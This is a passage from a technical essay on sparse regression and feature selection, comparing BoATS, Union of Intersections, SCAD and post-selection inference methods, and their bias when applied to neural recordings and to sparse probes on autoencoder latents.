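All three penalised methods shrank the large weights and gave many of the 200 irrelevant features nonzero weights. BoATS set almost all the irrelevant weights to zero, and its average estimates of the medium and large weights were close to the true values. Its overall error in the weights was smaller, and it predicted the output better with fewer features. It was least reliable for weights near the cut-off, because noise pushed their estimates above the cut-off in some splits and below it in others.

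Bouchard left out the relaxed lasso, which was designed to separate selection from shrinkage, and SCAD, arguing that researchers seldom use methods with two settings to tune. The simulation therefore shows that thresholding and refitting can beat penalised weights, but not whether thresholding selects features better than a lasso followed by a refit.

Bouchard then varied the sparsity and the number of samples. With fewer than about three samples per feature, every method estimated the weights badly. When samples barely outnumbered features, BoATS did considerably worse than the others, with highly variable weights and less accurate predictions. With about three or more samples per feature, BoATS generally had the smallest error in the weights, about as much variability as the other methods, and slightly better predictions.

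The initial OLS fit explains much of this. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance one, the variance of each OLS weight is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{train}} - p - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With 300 features, 1.5 samples per feature leaves 360 for training and a denominator of 59. Three samples per feature leaves 720 for training and a denominator of 419, which cuts the variance by a factor of seven. Below 1.25 samples per feature, the training set has fewer observations than features, and the initial fit has no unique solution.

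For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the initial fit would need at least 20,480 labelled texts, or about 49,000 at three samples per feature.

Next, Bouchard fixed the number of samples at three per feature and tried four distributions of the nonzero weights. As the true model became sparser, BoATS estimated the weights more accurately than the penalised methods, with variability similar to or slightly above the lasso's. However, it selected too few features, especially when the true weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has many weights close to zero. The shortfall was small for the other three distributions. Bouchard suggests that BoATS missed the features whose weights could not be estimated well because of the noise.

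When inputs are correlated, leaving out a feature changes what the other weights should be. In the earlier example, dropping one latent raised the other's weight from 1 to 1.5. The inputs in Bouchard's simulated data are independent, so leaving out a weak feature does little harm there. A tendency to select too few features is therefore more serious for a probe, whose inputs are correlated.

In the last sweep, which varied the noise, the number of features that BoATS selected fell steadily as noise increased, and its advantage in accuracy disappeared at the highest noise levels. With no noise, its error was more than 11 orders of magnitude smaller than that of the other methods. A gap is expected here because any OLS fit that includes all the relevant features recovers the exact weights when there is no noise and enough data, while a penalised fit still shrinks them.

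### Decoding speech

Bouchard also tried BoATS on electrical recordings from the surface of the human brain, over the areas that control speech. The model used the activity at the electrodes to predict the ratio of a spoken vowel's two lowest resonant frequencies, which differs between the vowels "a", "i" and "u". Over 2,502 utterances, it explained about 81% of the variation in this ratio ($R^2 = 0.81$).

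Most of that success came from telling the three vowels apart. The model did not predict differences between utterances of the same vowel, though separate models for each vowel could explain more than 30% of those differences. The recordings show that BoATS can predict well from real brain activity, but they cannot show whether its weights were right, because nobody knows the true weights. Bouchard also reports no other method's results on the same task.

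### Bolasso and stability selection

BoATS uses resampling mainly to tune the threshold and average the weights, while other methods use it to decide which features to keep. Bolasso, which Francis Bach introduced in 2008, fits a lasso to many bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original data. It keeps only the features that the lasso selects in every sample. A relevant feature should be selected nearly every time, while an irrelevant one should be selected in some samples and not others by chance.

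Bouchard, Bujan and colleagues (2017), in *Union of Intersections (UoI) for Interpretable Data Driven Discovery and Prediction*, restate Bach's guarantee. With $B$ bootstrap samples and a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the probability that Bolasso selects the wrong support is at most

$$A_1 B e^{-A_2 n} + A_3\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n} + A_4\frac{\log B}{B},$$

where the $A$'s are positive constants. The first term grows with $B$, because each additional sample is another chance to lose a relevant feature. The last term shrinks once $B$ is more than a few, because an irrelevant feature has to survive more samples. The bound assumes that the label really is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of constant variance, which is doubtful for a probe.

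Stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) relaxes the requirement by keeping any feature that the lasso selects in at least a chosen fraction of the resamples. Suppose the lasso selects a relevant feature in 98% of bootstrap samples and an irrelevant one in 60%. With 20 samples, requiring selection in all of them keeps the relevant feature only 67% of the time and the irrelevant one almost never. Requiring selection in at least 18 keeps the relevant feature 99% of the time and the irrelevant one 0.4% of the time.

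Neither method helps if an irrelevant feature is selected in nearly every resample. This can happen when it is strongly correlated with a relevant feature, because resampling the same texts preserves most of that correlation.

### Union of Intersections

Bouchard and colleagues combined Bolasso's selection with averaged OLS refits in a two-stage method called Union of Intersections (UoI). Its lasso version works as follows.

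**Selection**

1. Draw $B_1$ bootstrap samples of the data.
2. In each sample, fit the lasso at every penalty on a fixed list, and record which features get nonzero weights.
3. For each penalty, keep the features that appear in all $B_1$ samples. This intersection gives one candidate support per penalty.

**Estimation**

4. Draw $B_2$ new resamples, each with a training part and an evaluation part.
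5. In each resample, fit OLS to every candidate support on the training part, and measure its prediction error on the evaluation part.
6. Keep the weights from the support with the lowest error in that resample, with zeros for the features outside it.
7. Average these $B_2$ sets of weights. The final support is the union of the supports that won.

UoI's final estimate doesn't use the lasso's weights. Unlike BoATS, UoI doesn't require an OLS fit to all the features, so it can start with more features than observations. Bouchard and colleagues used it to predict body weight and motor performance in 365 mice from 11,563 genetic variants.

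Increasing the bootstrap count $B_1$ makes the intersection stricter, which removes more irrelevant features but also more relevant ones. Increasing the second bootstrap count, $B_2$, gives relevant features more chances to enter the union and makes the averaged weights more stable, but also lets in more irrelevant features.

Bouchard and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations and derived part of it for a variant that uses stability selection. Let $q$ be the probability that one estimation round selects every sufficiently strong relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. If we treat the $B_2$ rounds as independent, the probability that no round selects an irrelevant feature is at least $q^{B_2}$, and the probability that at least one round selects all the strong relevant features is at least $1-(1-q)^{B_2}$. For $q = 0.95$ and $B_2 = 20$, the first bound is only 36% and the second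 is almost 100%.

The same analysis shows that the variant's prediction error falls at the same rate as the lasso's, but it does not bound the bias of individual weights. Bouchard and colleagues base their description of the estimates as "nearly unbiased" on their simulations and on how OLS behaves when the support is right.

Their main comparison resembled the earlier test of BoATS, with 100 relevant features out of 300, but used 1,200 samples. UoI generally selected features most accurately and had the smallest weight errors and the best predictions. BoATS gave accurate, nearly unbiased estimates of the weights it kept, but its estimates of weights near the threshold varied a lot. SCAD, whose penalty levels off for large weights, predicted well and had very stable weights, but was only middling at selecting features and estimating their weights. The debiased lasso corrects the lasso weights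 for shrinkage, then keeps those that pass a significance test. It deleted too many features and predicted worst, although it selected features and estimated weights well overall.

UoI also did well across other weight distributions, sparsity levels and noise levels, though it had no advantage when most features were relevant. Some of its lead over the lasso must come from refitting alone, but the comparison again left out the relaxed lasso and a plain refit after the lasso, so we can't tell how much comes from refitting and how much from resampling.

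Bouchard and colleagues also tested a version for logistic regression, which many probes use. On three biomedical data sets, their version classified as accurately as a lasso-penalised logistic regression or slightly better. It used less than half as many features on one data set, about a twelfth as many on another and about an eighteenth as many on the third. Evidently, two probes can be equally accurate but use very different sets of features.

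### Tests with correlated inputs

In *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*, Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021) tested UoI, but not BoATS, on correlated inputs. They ran more than 28 million fits on simulated data with 500 features and 80 patterns of correlation. They also tested the lasso, the elastic net, SCAD and the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which, like SCAD, levels off for large weights.

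They measured the difficulty of each problem by

$$\alpha = \frac{\beta_{\min}^2\,\rho}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero weight and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The quantity $\rho$ measures how much of the relevant features' variation remains, in the worst case, after accounting for a rival set of features. If a relevant feature of variance one has a correlation of 0.9 with its only rival, for example, just 0.19 of its variance remains. A feature with a near-duplicate is therefore about as hard to detect as an independent feature with less than half its weight.

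The rate of false inclusions depended mainly on the method and hardly on $\alpha$. But as $\alpha$ fell, all the methods began to miss many more relevant features at about the same point. Below that point, they also dropped features with larger true weights and gave larger weights to irrelevant ones. In models with many relevant features, strong correlations and either few samples or much noise, the average weight of a falsely selected feature could reach five to ten times the average true weight, so a large weight in such models does not guarantee that the feature is relevant.

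In Kumar and colleagues' results, the method of choosing among candidate models mattered as much as the method that produced them. Besides cross-validation, they tried criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit on the data used for fitting and adds a penalty for each nonzero weight. For models with few relevant features, the table shows how far each selection fell short of the best achievable one, so lower numbers are better.

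| Method | 16 samples per feature, low noise: cross-validation | 16 samples per feature, low noise: BIC | 4 samples per feature, high noise: cross-validation | 4 samples per feature, high noise: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 35.2 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Elastic net | 33.1 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 15.4 |
| SCAD | 9.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| MCP | 7.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| UoI | 44.5 | 3.3 | 31.7 | 7.8 |

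UoI selected features worse than the plain lasso when it used cross-validation, but came close to SCAD and MCP when it used BIC. An irrelevant feature with a tiny weight barely affects held-out predictions, so cross-validation may not exclude it, and UoI's union can then add different irrelevant features from each resample. This seriously qualifies the 2017 results, because the original algorithm chooses supports by held-out error.

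SCAD with BIC was among the best selectors overall. Kumar and colleagues also report that UoI's averaged OLS fits estimate weights with less bias and variance than SCAD or MCP. For a probe with correlated features, one could reasonably select features with SCAD and BIC, then refit with OLS over resamples.

### Tests on neural recordings

*Improved inference in coupling, encoding, and decoding models* (Sachdeva, Livezey and colleagues, 2021) reduces false inclusions in UoI by choosing supports with BIC and taking the median of the weights instead of the average. A feature absent from more than half of the chosen supports then gets a weight of zero, whereas averaging normally gives it a nonzero weight even if it appears in only one.

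They applied this version to recordings from the brains of rats and monkeys and from mouse retinas. UoI gave sparser and more stable models than standard methods such as the lasso, with about the same predictive accuracy. When they predicted a rat's movements from its brain activity, for instance, the UoI model used fewer neurons. The distribution of the weights also changed, which would lead a neuroscientist to different conclusions about which neurons matter. As with the speech recordings, the true weights are unknown, so the evidence for the sparser models is their stability and the results of simulations. In a simulation that included BoATS, UoI again selected the most accurate support and had the smallest error in the weights.

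The method still needs tuning. Ruiz, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse, Low-bias, and Scalable Estimation of High Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, adapted UoI to time series and replaced the strict intersection with an adjustable threshold, as in stability selection. They found no default settings that worked best everywhere. They also warned that chance correlations in a few bootstrap samples can enter the model through the union.

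Their version resamples blocks of consecutive observations because neighbouring points in a time series depend on each other. Neighbouring tokens in a text do too, so for a probe trained on every token, it is safer to resample whole texts. Resampling individual tokens would treat neighbouring ones as independent evidence and make the selected features look more stable than they are.

Estimates can also be stable but wrong when something important is missing from the data. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict one neuron's activity from a stimulus and from other recorded neurons. When unrecorded neurons drive several recorded ones, as they often do, standard methods tend to overestimate how strongly the recorded neurons affect each other and underestimate the effect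 of the stimulus. In simulations, the estimates were wrong in a consistent direction and varied little between runs of the fitting algorithm, so checking their stability would not have revealed the error.

Neither selecting a sparse set of features nor adding a term for the unrecorded activity removed the error by itself, but combining that term with accurate selection could. The researchers used UoI for selection in some of these models, and it tended to include irrelevant features. They considered this less harmful than omitting relevant ones, because an omission distorts the remaining weights, while an irrelevant feature may get a weight near zero.

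A probe on SAE latents has missing inputs, even though researchers can record every activation in the neural network, because the latents reconstruct the activation vector only approximately. If the part they leave out helps predict the label, latents correlated with that part will receive some of the weight it would have had.

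## The bias that remains after refitting

Refitting removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty, but two other sources of bias remain. Researchers usually estimate the weights from the same labels they used to select the features, so they tend to keep features whose weights are overestimated by chance. Leaving a feature out can also bias the weights of the features that stay in.

### Selecting and estimating from the same labels

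Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other features. Its OLS estimate is right on average and has a standard error of 0.5. A researcher keeps the feature only if the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero (above 1 or below −1), which is close to an ordinary 5% significance test. Refitting leaves the feature's weight unchanged because it is uncorrelated with the others.

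The estimate exceeds 1 in half of all samples. (It falls below −1 in about 3 samples in 100,000, which we can ignore.) If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the upper half averages 0.8 standard errors above the centre:

$$E[\hat\beta \mid \text{kept}] \approx 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.40 .$$

If we count the weight as zero whenever the researcher drops the feature, the average over all samples is $0.5 \times 1.40 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.70$. The weight is therefore 40% too large on average when the researcher keeps the feature, but 30% too small on average over all samples.

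For a true weight $\theta$, a standard error $\tau$ and a cut-off $c$, the average that counts zeros is

$$m(\theta) = \theta\,P(\text{kept}) + \tau\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\theta}{\tau}\right) - \varphi\!\left(\frac{c+\theta}{\tau}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Dividing by $P(\text{kept})$ gives the average over the samples that keep the feature. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the results are:

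| True weight | Chance of keeping the feature | Average weight when kept | Average weight counting zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A feature with a true weight of 0.5 seldom survives thresholding, but when it does, its estimated weight is almost as large as that of a feature with a true weight of 1. The estimated weight of an irrelevant feature averages zero only because positive and negative errors cancel. When such a feature survives, its average absolute weight is 1.19. For true weights of 2 or more, both biases are below 2%.

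### Averaging over resamples

BoATS and Union of Intersections refit on many resamples and average the weights, counting a weight as zero in each resample that drops its feature. If every resample were a fresh data set, the average for a true weight of 1 would approach 0.70. So averaging brings back some of the shrinkage that refitting removed, at least for weights near the cut-off.

However, bootstrap samples all come from one data set, so their estimates scatter around that data set's estimate $\hat\beta$, not around the true weight. The average is therefore close to $m(\hat\beta)$ instead of $m(\theta)$. For example, the bootstrap average is 1.38 if the data give an estimate of 1.5, and 0.20 if they give 0.5. Drawing more bootstrap samples makes these averages more precise but does not move them toward 1.

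Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, derived this function for uncorrelated features. They describe the averaging as a form of soft thresholding, which is what the lasso does to such features. Unlike the lasso, the averaging hardly shrinks large weights. An estimate of 3 stays at 3.00, while a lasso with the same cut-off would return 2.

Averaging over bootstrap samples has been found to help most when the true weight is between one and three standard errors, mainly because it reduces variance, and to do slight harm when the true weight is zero. For the feature with a true weight of 1, it lowers the mean squared error from 0.63 to 0.35. The expected weight rises from 0.70 to 0.78, so some of the bias remains. OLS without selection would have an error of only 0.25. Thresholding does better than OLS when the true weight is close to zero, and at exactly zero its error is 0.07, against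 0.25 for OLS.

BoATS draws random 80% subsets instead of bootstrap samples. An average over subsets has the same expected value as the estimate from one subset, so with a fixed cut-off, averaging reduces variance but doesn't change the bias.

### Leaving out correlated features

Let the label be $y = a + c$, where the features $a$ and $c$ both have variance one and their correlation is 0.8. If selection drops $c$, the refitted weight on $a$ estimates

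$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 .$$

More data will only bring the estimate closer to 1.8, which is 80% too large as the weight of $a$ in the full predictor. Statisticians call the difference omitted-variable bias. For a selected set $S$ and omitted features $O$, it is

$$\beta_S(P) - \beta_S = \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{SO}\,\beta_O ,$$

where $\beta_S$ and $\beta_O$ hold the weights in the full predictor and $\Sigma_{SO}$ holds the covariances between selected and omitted features.

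Averaging over resamples can hide this error. Suppose a method keeps exactly one of the two features in each resample and, because of noise, keeps each one half the time. Then $a$ gets a weight of about 1.8 in half the resamples and 0 in the rest. The average of 0.9 looks nearly right, although no resample gives a weight close to it.

Omitting a relevant feature can also make an irrelevant one look important. *In Defense of the Indefensible* (Zhao, Shojaie and Witten, 2017) gives an example in which two uncorrelated features each have a weight of 1, and a third, with a weight of 0, has a correlation of 0.6 with both. If selection drops one of the relevant features, refitting gives the other a weight of 0.44 and the irrelevant one 0.94.

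The lasso can do even worse in this example. The irrelevant feature has a covariance of 1.2 with the label, while each relevant feature has a covariance of 1, so the irrelevant feature enters first. If the features have variances of one and the squared error is averaged over texts, the lasso with a penalty between 0.7 and 1.2 selects only the irrelevant feature, even with unlimited data. Refitting then gives that feature a weight of 1.2.

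### Why the oracle property does not protect weak features

Fan and Li, who introduced SCAD in 2001, proved that with suitable tuning it has what they called the oracle property. As the sample grows, SCAD sets the irrelevant weights to zero with probability approaching one, and its estimates of the other weights have the same limiting distribution as if the researcher had known from the start which features were relevant.

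Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, explain why this guarantee is misleading. It holds for each fixed weight as the sample grows, but smaller weights need larger samples, and no sample is large enough for every possible weight.

Their simplest example is Hodges' estimator, which keeps a sample mean if it is larger than $n^{-1/4}$ in absolute value and otherwise replaces it with zero. With noise of variance one and 10,000 observations, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. A true value of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test would almost certainly detect it, but Hodges' estimator sets it to zero in all but about 3 samples in 10 million. With a million observations, the cut-off falls to about 0.032 but rises from 10 to 32 standard errors. The estimator then detects 0.05 reliably but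 almost always misses 0.02, which is 20 standard errors from zero.

The same happens to any method that sets irrelevant weights to zero with probability approaching one. Leeb and Pötscher prove that $n$ times its worst-case mean squared error grows without limit, while the same quantity for OLS stays bounded. The worst-case bias of each weight, measured in standard errors, also grows without limit.

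The proof starts from the fact that the method almost always returns zeros when all the true weights are zero. We cannot reliably distinguish a weight of $s/\sqrt n$ from zero with any data set, so in large samples the method almost always returns zero for that weight too. The error is then $s/\sqrt n$, which is $s$ standard errors when the noise and the feature both have variance one. We can make $s$ as large as we like.

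BIC, which selected features well in the earlier correlated simulations, has the same weakness in a milder form. For a single feature, it amounts to a cut-off of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors, which is 3.0 with 10,000 texts and 3.7 with a million. It would drop a feature whose true weight is two standard errors from zero about 85% of the time with 10,000 texts and 96% of the time with a million.

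A cut-off fixed at two standard errors avoids this growing loss but keeps about 5% of irrelevant features at any sample size. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary were irrelevant and independent, it would keep about 750. *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Pötscher and Leeb, 2007) shows that the same trade-off applies to hard thresholding, the lasso and SCAD. When features are uncorrelated and the cut-offs are equal, all three methods drop a given feature in the same samples.

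Simulations can miss the problem if every relevant weight is large. Fan and Li tested SCAD on eight variables, three with weights of 3, 1.5 and 2 and five with weights of zero. Leeb and Pötscher repeated the test with slightly different weights, some of them close to zero but not exactly zero. When SCAD was tuned to have the oracle property, its worst-case error relative to OLS increased with the sample size. This matters for probes because if a network spreads a property over many neurons, each may have only a small predictive weight.

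The error in a selected weight is also hard to estimate. Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, prove that no method, including resampling, can estimate the distribution of a selected weight accurately for all possible true weights at once, however large the sample. The problem arises when some true weights are within a few standard errors of zero. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), also by Leeb and Pötscher, extends the result to the distribution averaged over all selection outcomes. The spread of a weight across bootstrap samples is therefore not a reliable error bar when selection was a close call.

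### Fresh labels for the refit

The simplest remedy is to select features on one part of the data and refit on the other, an idea that Zhao and colleagues trace to Cox in 1975. The chance patterns that helped a feature get selected in the first part do not carry over to the second, so in the worked example the expected weight given selection falls from 1.40 to 1.00.

Splitting the data in half raises the standard error from 0.5 to 0.71. A cut-off of two standard errors then rises to 1.41, and the chance of selecting the feature falls from 50% to 28%. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but if the splits that drop the feature count as zeros, the expected weight is only 0.28. The researcher can avoid this by averaging only the splits that selected the feature, or by choosing the features once and refitting on new data.

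Collecting new data for a probe may require little more than running the network on more labelled texts. A second sample as large as the first keeps both the original standard error and the original chance of selection. As with resampling, each text should be entirely in one sample or the other.

Sample splitting estimates the best weights for the selected features, $\beta_S(P)$. In the example above, if the researcher drops $c$ based on the first half of the data, refitting on the second half still gives $a$ a weight of 1.8.

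### Conditioning on the lasso's choice

Selective inference uses all the data both to select features and to refit the weights, and corrects for the selection mathematically. Lee and colleagues worked out the method for the lasso in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), treating the activations and the penalty as fixed.

1. Find all the label vectors $y$ for which the lasso would select the same features with the same signs. They form a region with flat sides, $\{Ay \le b\}$.
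2. Write the refitted weight as a weighted sum of the labels, $\eta^\top y$. Hold fixed the part of the labels that is independent of this sum. The region then confines the weight to an interval.
3. Treat the weight as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of that interval. The 95% confidence interval contains every true weight for which the observed value would not fall in the most extreme 2.5% on either side.

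*Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) calls the result behind the second step the polyhedral lemma. The approach also works for other selection methods whose regions have flat sides (*More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, 2018).

In the worked example, a lasso whose cut-off is 1 keeps the feature in the same samples as the threshold does. If the estimate is 1.4, the usual 95% interval (0.42 to 2.38) excludes zero, but the corrected interval (−1.00 to 2.35) includes it. An estimate just above the cut-off is weak evidence that the true weight isn't zero, because a feature with a true weight of zero would also give such an estimate in the rare samples where the lasso keeps it. If the estimate is 2.4, the correction makes little difference, moving the lower end of the interval only from 1.42 to 1.36.

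The corrected intervals apply to the weights in the selected set, so when $c$ is dropped they are again intervals for 1.8. They are exact only if the label noise is normal with known variance, and labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$ do not have normal noise. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Asymptotics of selective inference*, prove that the method still works in large samples without normality, as long as no single label has too much influence and the interval from the second step is neither too narrow nor too far from zero. The label need not be a linear function of the activations.

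### Intervals that cover every possible support

Selective inference needs an exact description of how the researcher selected the features. Often there isn't one, because people try several penalties, look at the results and drop features that seem odd. In *Valid post-selection inference* (2013), Berk and colleagues proposed intervals that remain valid after any selection procedure, including an informal one. Each interval has the form

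$$\hat\beta_{j,S} \pm K\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_{j,S}),$$

where they choose $K$ so that, with 95% probability, the intervals for every feature in every possible support contain their targets simultaneously. Whichever support the researcher picks, the intervals for it are then among those covered.

Simultaneous coverage within each support separately would not be enough because, as *Inference post region selection* (2025) explains, a selection method may tend to choose exactly those supports whose intervals miss their targets. Without any assumption about the selection method, $K$ cannot be smaller, but *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) notes that $K$ may be much larger than necessary for a particular method.

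With $p$ features, the intervals must cover $p\,2^{p-1}$ weights, or 5,120 for ten features. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper bound on $K$ that grows like $0.866\sqrt p$, which is about 111 for 16,384 latents. If the researcher commits in advance to supports of at most ten latents, a simple correction for the number of comparisons gives $K \approx 13$ instead of the usual 1.96. Keeping the interval at its usual width would then require about 44 times as many texts.

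These intervals do not correct the estimates at their centres. In the worked example, the average selected weight is still 1.40, and the interval is just wide enough to allow for the error. The target for $a$ without $c$ is still 1.8.

### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso aims at the weight in the full predictor instead. It starts from the lasso weights and corrects one feature at a time, using only the part of that feature that the others cannot predict. For feature $j$, let $z_j$ be what remains of the feature after a second lasso has predicted it from all the others. The corrected weight is

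$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{debiased}} = \hat\beta_j^{\text{lasso}} + \frac{z_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}})}{z_j^\top x_j} .$$

In the earlier example, $y = a + c$, suppose the lasso sets the weight on $a$ to 0.9 and drops $c$. The part of $a$ that $c$ cannot predict is $z = a - 0.8c$. The covariance of $z$ with the unexplained part of the label, $0.1a + c$, is 0.036, and its covariance with $a$ is 0.36. The correction is the ratio of the two, 0.1, which raises the weight on $a$ to its true value of 1 even though the lasso dropped $c$.

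In practice the second lasso will not predict $a$ perfectly either. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler (2015) explain in *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* why small errors do little harm. They set up the equation for the weight of interest so that its derivative with respect to all the other quantities is zero at their true values. Suppose we set the weight on $c$ to 0.8 instead of 1, and use 0.7 instead of 0.8 to predict $a$ from $c$. The estimated weight on $a$ is off by only 0.05, because the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If we fixed the weight on $c$ at 0.8 and regressed the rest of the label on $a$ itself, the weight on $a$ would be off by 0.16.

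Double selection, a related select-and-refit method, runs one lasso to predict the label and another to predict the feature of interest, then refits with every feature that either lasso selected. Here the second lasso would select $c$ because $c$ is correlated with $a$.

Both methods work only if a few features can approximate the average label well. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) call this condition approximate sparsity in *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models*. The debiased lasso also returns a nonzero weight for almost every feature, so a researcher who wants a short list has to select again. Reading only the largest debiased weights would bring back the selection bias.

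### A defence of naive refitting

Ordinary confidence intervals computed after refitting sometimes work, even though they ignore how the features were selected. Zhao and colleagues set out to explain a 2015 simulation in which such intervals were too narrow after best subset selection but had roughly the right coverage after the lasso.

Their explanation is that the lasso can select the same features in nearly every sample. As the sample grows, its choice may settle on the set it would select from noiseless labels. The noise then doesn't influence the selection, so refitting on the same data introduces no selection bias. They prove this under the following conditions.

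- The activations are fixed, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus independent noise with few extreme values.
- The penalty is somewhat larger than the best one for prediction, and the researcher chooses it without looking at the labels.
- There is a gap between strong and weak weights, and the weak features that the lasso leaves out contribute little in total.
- No small group of features is close to collinear, and the features as a whole are not too strongly correlated.
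- The penalty is not close to a value at which a feature enters or leaves the probe.

The intervals also require that no single text dominate a refitted weight. These conditions are weaker than those for finding exactly the relevant features, because they allow the lasso to settle on the wrong set. In the example where it selects only the irrelevant feature, the ordinary interval can be valid for the refitted weight of 1.2, even though that feature's weight in the full predictor is 0.

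Zhao and colleagues tested the intervals with 100 correlated features and 300 to 500 observations. When the penalty did not depend on the labels, the 95% intervals contained their targets 94% to 98% of the time. When the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, which researchers commonly use to tune probes, coverage was usually a little too low and fell to 91% in the worst case. The cross-validated penalty varies with the labels, so the selected set of features varies too.

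The simulations were favourable in that they had a clear gap between strong and weak weights. One feature had a weight of 1 and four had weights of 0.1. A probe may instead have weights of every size, including some close to the cut-off.

The weights can also be biased even when coverage is good. In the worked example, the estimates average 1.40 in the samples that keep the feature, yet the ordinary 95% interval contains the true weight of 1 in 95% of those samples. Before the cut-off, the interval is too low to contain the true weight in 2.5% of samples and too high in another 2.5%. The cut-off removes half of the samples, including all those with intervals that are too low, so intervals that are too high make up 5% of the rest. Coverage falls to 84% for a true weight of 0.5 and to zero for a true weight of 0.

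### When select-and-refit is unbiased

Suppose the average label is a weighted sum of the activations, so that $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$. For fixed activations and a selected set $S$, the refitted weights have the bias

$$E[\hat\beta_S \mid \hat S = S] - \beta_S = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top E[\varepsilon \mid \hat S = S] + (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top X_O\,\beta_O .$$

The term with $\varepsilon$ is the selection bias, which is 0.40 in the worked example. The term with $\beta_O$ is the omitted-variable bias, which is 0.8 when $c$ is missing. For the weights to be unbiased, the two must add up to zero. Barring a coincidence in which they cancel, this requires both of the following:

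- **No selection bias.** The noise in the labels must average out over the data sets that lead to this selection, so that $X_S^\top E[\varepsilon \mid \hat S = S] = 0$. Refitting on independent labels guarantees this, and so does a selection method that would choose the same features whatever the noise.
- **No omitted-variable bias.** The combined contribution of the omitted features must be uncorrelated with every selected feature, so that $X_S^\top X_O\,\beta_O = 0$. This holds if every omitted feature has zero weight in the full predictor.

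Refitted weights can be biased even when the method happens to select the right features. The feature in the worked example belongs in the probe, but its weight averages 1.40 in the samples that keep it. If the researcher averages over resamples and counts dropped features as zeros, the average is unbiased only if the method also selects every relevant feature practically every time.

If the researcher wants only the best weights for the selected features, $\beta_S(P)$, the omitted features no longer matter, and fresh labels are enough, at least in large samples.

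## Sparse probes on neurons and autoencoder latents

Interpretability researchers usually fit a sparse probe by scoring each feature separately, keeping the highest-scoring few and fitting a logistic regression to those. They seldom use BoATS or the relaxed lasso. The usual method suits their usual purpose of learning how well a handful of features can predict a label. It is less suited to interpreting the weights, because it leaves both selection bias and omitted-variable bias in them.

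### How researchers choose the features

Gurnee and colleagues start with the neurons whose average activation differs most between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. They fit a logistic probe to these neurons, keep the ones with the largest weights, fit a new probe to those, and repeat until $k$ neurons remain. For small $k$, they can instead use a search that provably finds the best set. Either way, they then retrain a logistic probe on the $k$ neurons.

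Like BoATS, this procedure deletes small weights and refits the rest. But BoATS deletes weights once, using a threshold tuned on held-out data, while Gurnee and colleagues set $k$ themselves and compare several values. Their procedure also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. If a neuron's activations were ten times larger, its weight would be ten times smaller, and a rule that keeps the largest weights would be less likely to keep it. BoATS avoids this by comparing each weight with its typical size on shuffled labels, which would shrink by the same factor. Standardizing the activations first would remove this dependence from Gurnee and colleagues' procedure.

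Most probes on SAE latents don't use repeated cuts. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, fits a logistic probe directly on the $k$ latents with the largest difference in class means. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the same method with 4,000 training texts per task and $k$ from 1 to 32. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also selects latents this way, taking 16 or 128 from SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents, using at most 1,024 training texts. It then fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The penalty shrinks the final weights, and no refit follows to remove the shrinkage.

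The difference in class means is proportional to a latent's covariance with the label. It ignores correlations between latents, which BoATS accounts for by fitting all the features together. Suppose two latents each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the best predictor gives them weights of 1 and −0.8. The second latent's covariance with the label is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so its mean is the same in both classes and the filter drops it. Refitting without it reduces the first latent's weight from 1 to 0.36.

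The filter can also keep latents with no obvious connection to the label. When Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest mean differences included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. They asked a language model to rank the eight by relevance and kept only the top one. On texts in a different language, this raised the probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive text above a random negative one) by 0.024.

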